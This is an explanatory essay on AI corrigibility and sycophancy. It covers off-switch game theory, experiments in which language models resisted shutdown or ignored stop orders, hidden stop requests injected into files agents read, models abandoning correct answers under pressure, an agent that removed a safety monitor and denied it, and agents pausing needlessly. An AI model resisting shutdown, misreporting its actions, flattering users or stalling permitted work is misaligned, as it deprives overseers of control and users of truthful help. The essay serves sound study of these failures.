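Suppose that, once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values going outside at 1, because carrying the box is the best action there. Sarsa averages over what actually happens, including shutdowns, and gets 0.5, so the robot learns to sort boxes instead, which is worth 0.6. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa isn't. They also give a simple fix for Sarsa: update the table with an action drawn from the agent's own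 policy instead of the forced one.

These proofs assume a finite environment in which the agent repeatedly tries every action in every state. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers commonly use such methods for agentic training, so they can't rely on the theorem there. If training included stop orders and scored every halted attempt as a failure, a model could acquire the warehouse robot's bias. Orseau and Armstrong also exclude scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly shutdown, which an agent should prepare for by bringing its work to a safe point.

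### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a robot that accepts a stop order because the order gives it information. This is nearly the opposite of a safely interruptible robot, which learns nothing from being stopped. The robot in the paper is designed to do whatever is good for the human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human either allow the plan or switch the robot off.

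Suppose the migration agent is about to delete the old table. It believes with probability 0.6 that the deletion is worth +10 to the user, and with probability 0.4 that it is worth −10, because another team still needs the table. Switching off is worth 0. If the user always makes the right choice, the expected values are

$$\text{Act: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

$$\text{Defer: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

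Deferring is worth 4 points more than acting, because there is a 0.4 chance of a mistake and preventing it would save the user 10 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could turn out well or badly.

Real users make mistakes. If this user chooses wrongly with probability $e$, whether the deletion is good or bad, deferring is worth

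$$0.6 \times (1 - e) \times 10 + 0.4 \times e \times (-10) = 6 - 10e$$

Deferring to the user beats acting without asking only if $e$, the chance that the user chooses wrongly, is below 0.4. If the user tosses a coin, $e$ is 0.5 and deferring is worth 1, the same as acting would be worth if random power cuts stopped the agent half the time.

The limit depends on how confident the agent is. If it thinks the deletion is good with probability $p$, acting is worth $20p - 10$ and deferring is worth $10p - 10e$, so it should defer only if $e < 1 - p$, meaning that the human is wrong less often than the agent expects to be. An agent that is 99 per cent sure would defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and find a similar trade-off. They think a robot is sometimes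 right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

A designer could make an agent defer more by making it less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with more doubt than its evidence justifies creates less value for the human. They also found that this loss grows when the agent has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between a robot too certain to let a fallible human switch it off and one too uncertain to be useful.

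The result also depends on the game's simplicity. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could learn about the human's goals from another source, it might have a reason to disable the switch, investigate for itself and then decide. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a game with many rounds. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a machine learns a person's goals by working with them.) If the human rejects the robot's first proposal and tells it to shut down, the robot may do better by staying on and proposing something else. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", removes this problem, because a person who still says "off" must want the robot to shut down.

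The essay also points out that people make more mistakes when they judge long plans, and that questions take up their attention. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but almost useless. In the migration example, the agent should delete the table without asking if the burden of asking even a perfect judge would exceed 4.

### When the agent's model is wrong

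The off-switch game works as intended only if the agent is uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which it isn't. In one, the agent knows that the human has one of two sets of preferences, but a programming error has reversed a sign in its reward formula. One course of action actually gains 2 under the first set and loses 50 under the second, but the faulty agent calculates a gain of 2 or 54. The agent can learn from a stop order which preferences the human has, but it continues anyway because it calculates a gain under both.

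In Carey's example, the error is present 10 per cent of the time and the harmful preferences half the time, so there is a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of cases. The average loss of 2.5 is more than everything the agent can gain in the other cases. If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown commands, the human can follow a strategy with an average payoff of 0.9. But the expected loss returns if the faulty agent can find a course of action to which the command doesn't apply. Utility indifference doesn't reliably prevent this either. One version works if avoiding the shutdown button leaves the agent slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the agent even slightly better off.

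Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little of the system as possible. Ideally, a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, would override the agent's actions even when its goals and beliefs contain serious errors. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and should preferably have a slight incentive to keep it.

Researchers have disagreed about how damaging this objection is. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether it is an advantage or a flaw that such agents don't always obey. Milli and colleagues, who saw it as an advantage, suggested that an agent follow orders for a trial period and check how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, the agent should keep following orders. Carey replied that an agent unable to tell a good action from a bad one could predict the orders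 perfectly, pass the check, and then carry out the bad action.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* offers a different defence, arguing that every method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly and that perfect obedience may not even be desirable in an assistant. When the agents in its examples fail to shut down, they mostly pause or wait for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the human has just rejected. That may be safe enough in many cases. But those agents go wrong because the game has more rounds or the human makes mistakes, whereas Carey's faulty agent continues with the harmful action itself. Carey's suggestion of a separate shutdown module is more promising, since it seems feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework. Several years later, *Human Control* (2023) reported that no algorithm yet gave systems an incentive to accept corrections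 across plausible toy examples.

Today's coding agents already have a crude form of Carey's module, because the software that runs the model can stop executing the model's commands. That is enough for one agent on one computer. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) points out that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere, such as when an agent has access to other systems. The EU AI Act requires a way to bring high-risk systems "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez argues that laws rarely specify who may order the halt, on what evidence, or what counts as safe. Only seven of the forty governance instruments Perez surveyed contain binding requirements about stopping.

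### Models that kept working

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models obey shutdown instructions. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that they were about to be shut down. Without an instruction to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted it in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

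Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no advance warning, the model complied immediately in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. Any other next step counted as a failure, so this doesn't mean that Gemini resisted shutdown in the other 93 per cent. Warning the model that it should allow a shutdown raised immediate compliance to 84 per cent. An instruction that made the order of priority explicit and explained how to comply raised it to 100 per cent, even when the prompt added that a newer model would replace Gemini. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the clearer instructions.

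Google DeepMind concluded that the models had received conflicting instructions and were trying to finish what looked like their main task. All three models also complied every time the shutdown came after the task was complete, which is hard to explain by a strong wish to survive. A critic replying to the post objected that "I can't finish if I'm switched off" is the very reasoning theorists had predicted. On this reading, the results with the clearer prompt show only that the models currently give explicit instructions more weight, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. A defender of the findings answered that wanting to finish one task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the first is enough to explain the results.

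Neither side treats these results as proof that models value survival for its own sake, so their disagreement is fairly narrow. It affects the choice of remedy, since clear instructions can resolve a conflict between two orders but might not contain a general drive. It matters less for interruptibility, because an agent that ignores a stop order to finish some maths problems has failed to stop, whatever its reason. Thorstad adds that this was a single, harmless task and that most of the trouble came from one model.

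In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published *ShutdownMod*, a much broader test. They inserted six kinds of shutdown request into records of agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. The 63,000 tests drew on two sets of benchmark tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the trusted operator. Overall, the models failed to comply with 0.8 per cent of requests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

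Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tests without signatures. In a third test, they hid a stop request in files and other data that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The right response was to ignore it. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
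| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When requests were unsigned, the models that were best at obeying genuine requests were also the easiest for an outsider to stop. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the hidden requests but also 23 per cent of the genuine ones. Once it could check who had sent a request, it complied with every genuine one. Much of Fable 5's apparent resistance was therefore probably doubt about who had sent the requests. A developer can remove that doubt without changing how committed the agent is to its task.

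Doubt about whether a request is genuine doesn't explain every failure, since about 61 per cent of those on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed that it was. In about a quarter of the SWE-chat failures, the model gave the task's priority as its reason. Kimi confirmed one scheduled shutdown, then asked to postpone it because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. It also treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to hurry. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3 per cent early in the record to 1.2 per cent near the end, where models more often said that they had nearly finished. Terminal-Bench showed no such rise, so models don't always become more committed to a task as they get closer to finishing it.

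In the benchmark tests, most models that failed to comply continued the task without refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss them. These tests measure a model's next response to a recorded history, which another model may have produced. A model might behave differently after hours of its own work. Still, a failure rate of 1 per cent, though low for an ordinary instruction, is high for an emergency stop, particularly if a company runs thousands of agents.

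### Stopping without agreeing

An agent can obey a stop order and still disagree with it, and developers' published principles allow it to say so. Suppose an agent is migrating customer records and the user writes, "Stop, the script is copying customers twice." This message contains an order and a factual claim. The agent should stop because of the order, but it can still check the claim and report what it finds. The migration should stay paused until the user decides what to do.

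If the user writes only "The staging log shows duplicate keys", the user has given no order, and interruptibility doesn't determine what the agent should believe. An agent could have all five properties that Soares and colleagues list and still abandon a correct diagnosis as soon as someone questioned it. It could also dismiss the log report and keep copying until someone told it to stop.

The off-switch game comes closer to an answer because its agent considers how often the person is right. That is a reasonable way to assess a claim about a log, but a poor way to decide whether to obey a stop order, because an agent that overestimates its own judgement would ignore the people trying to correct it.

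## The case for one rule: revise for reasons, not for pressure

Supporters of a single disposition think a model can follow the same rule in a chat as forty steps into a migration. It should hold its position until a message gives it a reason to change, and annoyance, flattery and repetition don't count as reasons. In the most defensible version of the rule, the model revises its beliefs as far as new evidence warrants, and revises its goals when it receives a legitimate change of instruction, even if the user doesn't explain it. It stops work when someone entitled to give that order tells it to, whether or not it agrees. If it disagrees, it says so openly and doesn't pretend to be convinced.

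A model that followed this rule wouldn't need to work out whether it was chatting or acting as an agent, which is often unclear because a conversation can turn into a task and back again. The rule also forbids both stubbornness and giving in without a good reason, though its supporters have to hope that training can stop models from giving in this way without making them more stubborn.

### How much a message should change a model's mind

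Suppose a model has told a user that a date function handles leap years correctly, and is 80 per cent sure of it. The user replies, "Are you sure?" This user sends that message after 50 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should become

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.40}{0.52} \approx 0.77$$

The model should be slightly less sure and keep its answer. Now suppose that the user runs a test instead, and the test fails. A correct function would fail it 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because the test itself contains a mistake. A faulty function would fail it 60 per cent of the time, since the test may miss the fault. The model's confidence should then become

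$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.04}{0.16} = 0.25$$

and it should tell the user that the function is probably wrong. The table adds three more cases, all starting from 80 per cent.

| What happens | Chance if the answer is right | Chance if the answer is wrong | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user doesn't question the answer | 50% | 40% | 83% |
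| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 60% | 77% |
| A stranger who claims to be an expert doubts it | 30% | 55% | 69% |
| A known expert doubts it | 10% | 50% | 44% |
| A test fails | 5% | 60% | 25% |

If being questioned makes the model less confident, not being questioned has to make it more confident. Suppose it starts out 80 per cent confident and is as likely to be questioned as not. If a question would lower its confidence to 77 per cent, silence should raise it to 83, so that the average is still 80. A model that loses confidence whenever someone questions it, and gains none when nobody does, was either too confident at the start or is overreacting to the question.

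A known expert's doubt is evidence even without an argument. The expert in the table questions one right answer in ten and half of the wrong ones, so the doubt reflects knowledge that the expert hasn't spelled out. A model could reasonably ask what the expert has noticed. The stranger's doubt is weaker evidence because only half of the people who claim to be experts are, and the rest behave like the ordinary user. The model's initial confidence also matters. If it is 99.9 per cent sure that carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change, the known expert's doubt should leave it 99.5 per cent sure.

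The model should give very little weight to repeated challenges from the same user. A user who has asked "Are you sure?" once and learned nothing new will probably ask again regardless of whether the answer is right, so later questions add almost no evidence to the first. If the model treated each one as new evidence, the eighth would bring its confidence below 50 per cent.

In a choice between two answers, the model should switch when its confidence in its current answer drops below 50 per cent. The "Are you sure?" in the table should make it switch only if it was less than about 55 per cent sure beforehand, whereas the failed test should make it switch if it was less than about 92 per cent sure. It is therefore reasonable for the model to change some answers after an empty challenge, but only those that were close to guesses.

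### The first "Are you sure?" experiments

Early chat models changed their answers far more often than that. Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, had ten models do seven classification tasks, questioned each answer and then asked for a final one. The models changed 46 per cent of their answers on average, and every model became less accurate, with an average drop of 17 per cent. The lost accuracy matters more than the changes. The researchers questioned right and wrong answers alike, so in the experiment being questioned was no evidence of a mistake. With real users it is weak evidence of one, but a model that gave it only that much weight would have changed only the answers that were close to guesses, and would have lost very little accuracy.

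In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used the slightly stronger challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. To find out why, they also examined the human judgements that developers use in preference training. Raters were more likely to favour replies that matched the user's stated views, according to the summary in TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026). Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing, agreeable answer to a correct one.

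The same mechanism appeared in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to TWiT, OpenAI believed that several changes had together weakened a reward signal that limited sycophancy. One of those changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training.

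Some changes of answer are improvements, though, so counting every change as sycophancy exaggerates the problem. In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematical and medical questions, and the models changed their answers in about 58 per cent of cases. The paper calls a change from wrong to right "progressive" sycophancy (43.5 per cent of cases) and a change from right to wrong "regressive" (14.7 per cent).

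"Progressive sycophancy" is an odd name for a model correcting its mistake after someone has pointed it out. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, note that a model that adopts a user's correct belief may simply be updating appropriately. The model may also have been right by luck, if it would have adopted any belief the user expressed. To distinguish the two, researchers have to compare how often the same model changes its answer after good objections and after bad ones.

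*SycEval* also found that rebuttals with citations produced the highest rate of changes from right to wrong. This is a problem for a rule about reasons, because people can present pressure as evidence. A citation supports a claim only to the extent that the user would be less likely to produce it if the claim were false. If the user could just as easily have made it up, it deserves hardly more weight than the user's bare assertion. An agent with a browser can look up the source, but a chat model without one should say what the source would show if genuine and keep its answer in the meantime.

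### Chat models in 2026

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a test of 15 models at the COP31 climate conference. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that the researchers challenged the models' correct answers with increasing force, first with plain disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model gave up some correct answers, and some went on to endorse false claims, such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change.

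About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. That is a share of the changed answers, not of all answers, but it is still a bad result for the single rule, because plain disagreement should have moved the models least. Of the three, only fabricated evidence might have misled a model trying to follow the evidence.

The science writer Sam Illingworth points out that the UNESCO report doesn't give results for each model. In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, Illingworth (2026) therefore tried the same kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with three false claims about the climate and nine conversations for each tool. None of them changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini opened every reply by saying that the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, four of them after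 Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist.

Going quiet about a false claim is less serious than endorsing it, but the evidence didn't justify going quiet. Even a real climate scientist's unexplained doubt should hardly affect a conclusion this secure, and ChatGPT had no way to check the claim of expertise. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* shows that OpenAI had announced an update on 29 October to make GPT-6 less flattering for free and signed-out users. If Illingworth's version had that update, less flattering language didn't stop it from backing down when challenged by a supposed expert.

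In another small test, the podcast host Mikah Sargent told GPT-6, set to think for longer, that it was wrong about the capital of Australia and about whether 51 is a prime number. TWiT reports that the model kept each correct answer through three increasingly insistent messages, the last of which said that Sargent was getting frustrated. These results are much better than those of 2023, but neither test is large enough to find a rare fault. If a tool reversed itself in one conversation out of ten, a set of nine conversations would contain no reversals about 39 per cent of the time.

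In a far larger study, Liu and colleagues put 12,165 yes-or-no questions, taken from real Chinese searches, to versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". In some prompts the user added a belief, such as "I believe the answer is No", before the model had said anything. When that belief was wrong, DeepSeek with reasoning switched off changed 12.1 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones and another 18.4 per cent to "uncertain".

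Yet no model's overall accuracy dropped by more than 5.2 percentage points in these conditions. DeepSeek must therefore have corrected many other answers while the user was steering it toward wrong ones, so some of the changes were probably ordinary variation between prompts. Tests of whether models yield to pressure need a comparison in which the model answers twice and nobody objects.

Reasoning made all three models less likely to change a correct answer to "uncertain", but more likely to change "uncertain" to the user's wrong answer. Qwen did so for 56.1 per cent of the questions it had been unsure about. Liu and colleagues also told the models to judge the facts independently of the user's belief. This raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but didn't improve DeepSeek's or Doubao's, partly because some correct answers became "uncertain". A model that answers "uncertain" avoids agreeing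 with a false belief, but it also doesn't give a correct answer it had been able to give.

Models are more likely to give in during long arguments and on personal questions. TWiT describes a study from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M University in which a second AI played a user who persisted in a mistake for up to 25 turns. The share of conversations in which the model had given in rose as the turns went on. The university says companies have made substantial changes since then. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38 per cent of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships, according to figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in May 2026.

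Sargent's test also included a personal question. GPT-6 read about Alex, who cancelled on a friend's birthday dinner an hour before it started to finish some work. The model blamed Alex whether Sargent wrote as Alex or as the friend. But after "Alex" objected and then said that other people agreed, the model's firm verdict weakened to one that held "only slightly", though neither message contained a new fact about the dinner. The question had no correct answer to compare the verdict with, and a test that counted only reversals would have missed this change because the model still blamed Alex.

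### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both describe something close to the single rule. In the version of the Spec published in October 2026, OpenAI tells GPT to approach questions objectively. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains, a user can explicitly ask GPT to take a particular perspective, but GPT shouldn't infer such a request merely from what it thinks the user would like to hear. For example, GPT should argue for a user's layout when asked to "Make the best case for my layout", but should give an assessment if the user writes "I really think my layout is better".

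The Spec is now stricter about authority. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new version with the one from August, describes a new principle of supporting human oversight and correction. The principle sits at the top of the Spec's five levels, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and must obey orders to pause or abandon its work. It may not hide relevant information or obstruct a correction, even indirectly. If it disagrees with a decision, it should raise its concerns through a legitimate channel where one exists. The August version already barred the model from aiming to avoid shutdown, but had no separate principle about cooperating with oversight.

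The Spec's stated reason is that GPT's judgement can be wrong even when GPT is confident. This standard differs from Bayes' rule, under which a model that is 99.9 per cent sure can nearly always dismiss a doubt. The Spec relies on the model's confidence for factual questions, provided the model has good grounds, but not for oversight.

Anthropic's constitution (Askell et al.) makes the same division. It doesn't require Claude to defer to anyone, including Anthropic, about what is true or good, and it lets Claude decline to take part in something Claude finds seriously unethical. But Claude may not resist oversight by illegitimate means, however sure it is that it's right.

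The two companies justify these limits differently. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would end up deciding moral questions for everyone. Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as a description of character, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. Anthropic's approach fits more naturally with the idea of a single disposition, but the Spec's levels give a model more guidance on which of two conflicting messages to follow.

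Neither document is evidence of how models behave. OpenAI has measured compliance with the whole Spec and reports 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover matters such as tone as well as correction, so a model could score well overall and still give in too easily. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. A week before releasing that version, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

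### When an objection changes what counts as success

The rule is weakest when a user objects to a plan, since a plan can be bad just because the user dislikes its results. Suppose the migration agent is choosing between two layouts for the customer records. It scores each out of ten for speed and for how easy the tables are to read, and it believes speed matters more to the user.

| Layout | Speed | Readability | Total if speed counts for 70% | Total if speed counts for 40% |
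|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| One table | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

The agent chooses two tables. Then the user writes, "I don't like this. I'm the one who has to read it." This gives no evidence that the agent misjudged either layout, so each layout's two scores stay the same. But if the agent responds by lowering the weight on speed from 70 to 40 per cent, one table becomes the better choice. If it instead asked the user to prove that the first layout was wrong, it would be treating a preference as a claim of factual error.

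An agent can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If it treats every objection as a preference, it will give way whenever someone is displeased, and can describe this as respect for the user's wishes. The example suggests that the user can change the weights by stating a preference, but needs evidence to change the scores. "I care more about readability" is enough to change the weights, while "Two tables will be slower" is a claim that the agent can test. If half the code already uses two tables, the agent should also tell the user how much rework the change would require before making it.

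People don't always know how much each of their preferences matters to them, and what they want now may conflict with what they asked for earlier. 日本時事新聞 describes an example from the Spec in which a user has asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later tells it to order a lava cake. Under the Spec, GPT should ask whether the user means this as an exception or would like to wait before deciding. Placing the order without comment would ignore the earlier request, and refusing outright would give that request too much force.

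Asking works because a question takes little effort and the user is there to answer it. An agent working alone may have nobody to ask. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for hard cases. A hard case here might be a user who says "This feels wrong" about a layout and can't say why. The remark might reflect expertise the user can't put into words, a preference, or passing irritation, and each calls for a different response.

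### Facts, wishes and authority

By this point the rule has become a procedure for sorting messages, and a critic could reasonably ask whether it is still one disposition.

| Message | What it can change | Whose message counts | Does the model have to be convinced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The model's beliefs | Anyone's, according to its reliability | Yes |
| A new wish or instruction | The goal or the choice of plan | The user's or another principal's | No |
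| A stop order | Whether the work continues | That of anyone entitled to halt it | No |

An engineer from another team can correct the agent's belief about duplicate keys, but it's up to the user, not the engineer, to decide whether the company prefers one table. The user's authority doesn't extend to facts, such as whether a test failed. Weighing evidence and recognizing who has authority are different skills, so a model might weigh evidence well and still mistake a web page for its user. Training it to resist pressure on facts wouldn't necessarily teach it to stop on command, and might make it less likely to stop if it came to regard insistent orders as pressure.

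The rule's supporters can reply that people combine these skills all the time. A good accountant changes the format of a report when the client asks, refuses to change the total unless the client produces a missing invoice, and stops work when the client ends the contract. The accountant follows the same rule in all three cases, checking whether the client's message adds a fact, a decision or nothing.

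That is a fair defence of the rule as a description of good conduct, but a weaker one as a prediction about training, because a model that learns one of the accountant's habits doesn't thereby learn the rest. The stop order also fits the rule less well than the other two cases. In the off-switch game, the agent was meant to obey because an order is evidence about the user's interests, but it disobeyed when it was too sure of itself. A safe version of the single rule therefore has to treat a valid stop order as sufficient reason to stop, and developers have to train and test for that directly.

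How a model should sort a remark also depends on the setting. "I don't think we should be deleting that table" is probably an opinion if the user is discussing a design in chat, but an agent about to delete the table should probably pause when it gets the same message. The single rule can allow for this, since the setting is evidence of what the user means and a mistake does more harm once the table is gone. But a model that follows the rule will then behave quite differently in the two settings, so it has to identify correctly which one it is in.

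## The case for different behaviour in different settings

The developer of a product usually knows how people will use it, so the model doesn't have to work out its setting alone. People who favour different behaviour in different settings want developers to use that knowledge to decide how firm a model should be. The right amount of firmness depends on how fast things change, how much harm a mistake would do, whether a person is there to answer questions, and what the operator (the business that runs the product) wants. Someone can hold this view without believing that any single default is best.

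A person's presence matters because it affects how long an agent has to wait for an answer. Suppose the migration agent has to choose a date format for the new tables. It is 80 per cent sure which one the user wants, and a wrong guess would take 30 minutes to fix, so guessing loses 6 minutes on average. A user who is watching can answer in one minute, so the agent should ask. If the user has gone home and the agent can't continue without an answer, asking would lose the whole night, so the agent should guess and report its assumption. But no other step depends on deleting the old table, so leaving it until morning would barely delay the work. The agent should therefore wait for the user before deleting it, even if it is fairly sure the user wants it deleted.

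The risk of a costly mistake can also be a reason for an agent to stand firm against the user. For agents that handle money, Anthropic recommends a prompt that tells Claude never to release a payment itself, even if a person says they have checked and approved it. Claude should prepare the request and let a person release it. The same agent could still reword a report as soon as somebody asked.

Models aren't always meant to give way in chat. Willison quotes the instructions that Claude Fable 5.1 receives in Anthropic's chat apps, which tell it to "acknowledge what went wrong, stay on the problem, maintain self-respect" when someone is rude. They also warn it against excessive apology and surrender.

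### Separate models and separate modes

The simplest way to get two kinds of behaviour is to use two models. OpenAI describes its voice model GPT-Live as managing the spoken conversation and passing reasoning and tool use to another model or agent. A developer can then choose one model for its patience in conversation and another for its persistence in tasks. However, this adds a step to every correction. If a user says "Keep the old table after all" during a database migration, the voice model has to pass the correction to the model doing the migration.

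More often one general model does both jobs. Before the release of GPT-6, OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* recommended GPT-5.5 for most work in Codex, the company's coding agent, and offered a separate model only for especially fast tasks. Products like this rely on modes. In the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude reads files and answers questions but changes nothing. In Codex's Goal mode, according to OpenAI, the agent works towards a persistent objective until it finishes, pauses or needs more input. The user can pause, edit or clear the goal while the agent works.

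### Prompts that set initiative

Anthropic publishes two sample prompts with opposite instructions for Claude. One is to make changes by default and infer what an unclear request means. The other is to give information and recommendations unless the user explicitly asks for a change. If a user says "The old table looks redundant", an agent with the first prompt might start removing the table, while an agent with the second would explain what still depends on it.

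A prompt can also describe the situation and let the model infer how to act. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* suggests a prompt for cases where the model stops to ask permission for work the user has already requested. The prompt first tells the model that it is operating autonomously and that the user "is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task". It then tells the model to proceed with reversible steps and stop for destructive ones. Anthropic says the opening sentence, which describes the user's absence, accounts for much of the effect. This supports matching a model's firmness to its circumstances. But Anthropic gives no figures, and it warns that the prompt may make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

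OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption. This can halt work that the user expected it to continue. OpenAI presents the extra questions as a result of designing a better collaborator, and doesn't say how much more often Astra asks them. It also describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying coherent during long tasks, so asking more questions doesn't necessarily mean Astra is worse at keeping to a plan.

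Some of Astra's pauses come from instructions in project files. The model is more sensitive to these than earlier models were, and OpenAI warns that it may stop early when they are unclear or conflicting. OpenAI suggests asking the model to name the file that made it pause and quote the instruction. A developer who skipped this check might try to fix the model's disposition when the cause was a forgotten line in a file.

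Anthropic's models differ from one another too. Anthropic keeps a separate prompting guide for each recent model, and its index of the guides lists what sets each one apart from earlier models. These entries concern initiative and correction:

| Model | Points of difference |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Finishing long tasks, approvals, "caution that builds up" |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Finishing long tasks |
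| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Initiative and scope, mid-turn user messages |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Early stopping in long agent prompts, mid-turn user messages |

The phrase "caution that builds up" suggests that a model's firmness can drift within a session, which would make a setting chosen at the start less reliable later on. The entries on mid-turn messages, which users send while the agent is working, show that the response to an interruption can change between releases. A prompt that made one release suitably persistent could make the next ignore users, or have no effect.

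Some users make such adjustments themselves. The blogger tobert (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 had become "more obsessed with tasks" and wrote a prompt for interactive work, instructing the model to ask clarifying questions, push back on counterproductive ideas, and record or delegate problems outside the current job. tobert reports that the prompt undid most of the damage, but this is one person's impression of one model.

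### When to ask for approval

An agent can ask for approval before it starts work or when it has something to show. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude first explores the code and writes a plan, which the user can edit before letting Claude carry it out. Anthropic recommends this for changes to several files or when the user is unsure of the approach, but not for a change the user could describe in one sentence. In the migration, a user who reads "Step 41: delete the old table" in the plan can remove that step before any work depends on it. Approval also justifies some firmness later, because the agent is keeping to decisions the user has seen.

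OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-6 instructs the model to finish all the work it already has authority to do before asking for approval, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result". The migration agent would build the new tables, switch the code over and prepare the deletion, and only then ask. The user could judge the actual tables instead of a description of them, but rejecting them would waste more work. Asking late works well when the work is easy to undo, but when the design is in doubt it is better to ask early.

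Asking for permission more often doesn't necessarily give people more control. By default, Claude Code asks before it writes files or runs commands, and Anthropic admits that after the tenth approval "you're just clicking through". In auto mode, Anthropic's alternative, a second model reviews commands and blocks risky ones, such as those that exceed the scope of the task, so the person has fewer decisions to make. This might not protect a user who has changed their mind about, for example, deleting an old table, because the deletion was part of the original task.

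### Stop, queue and steer

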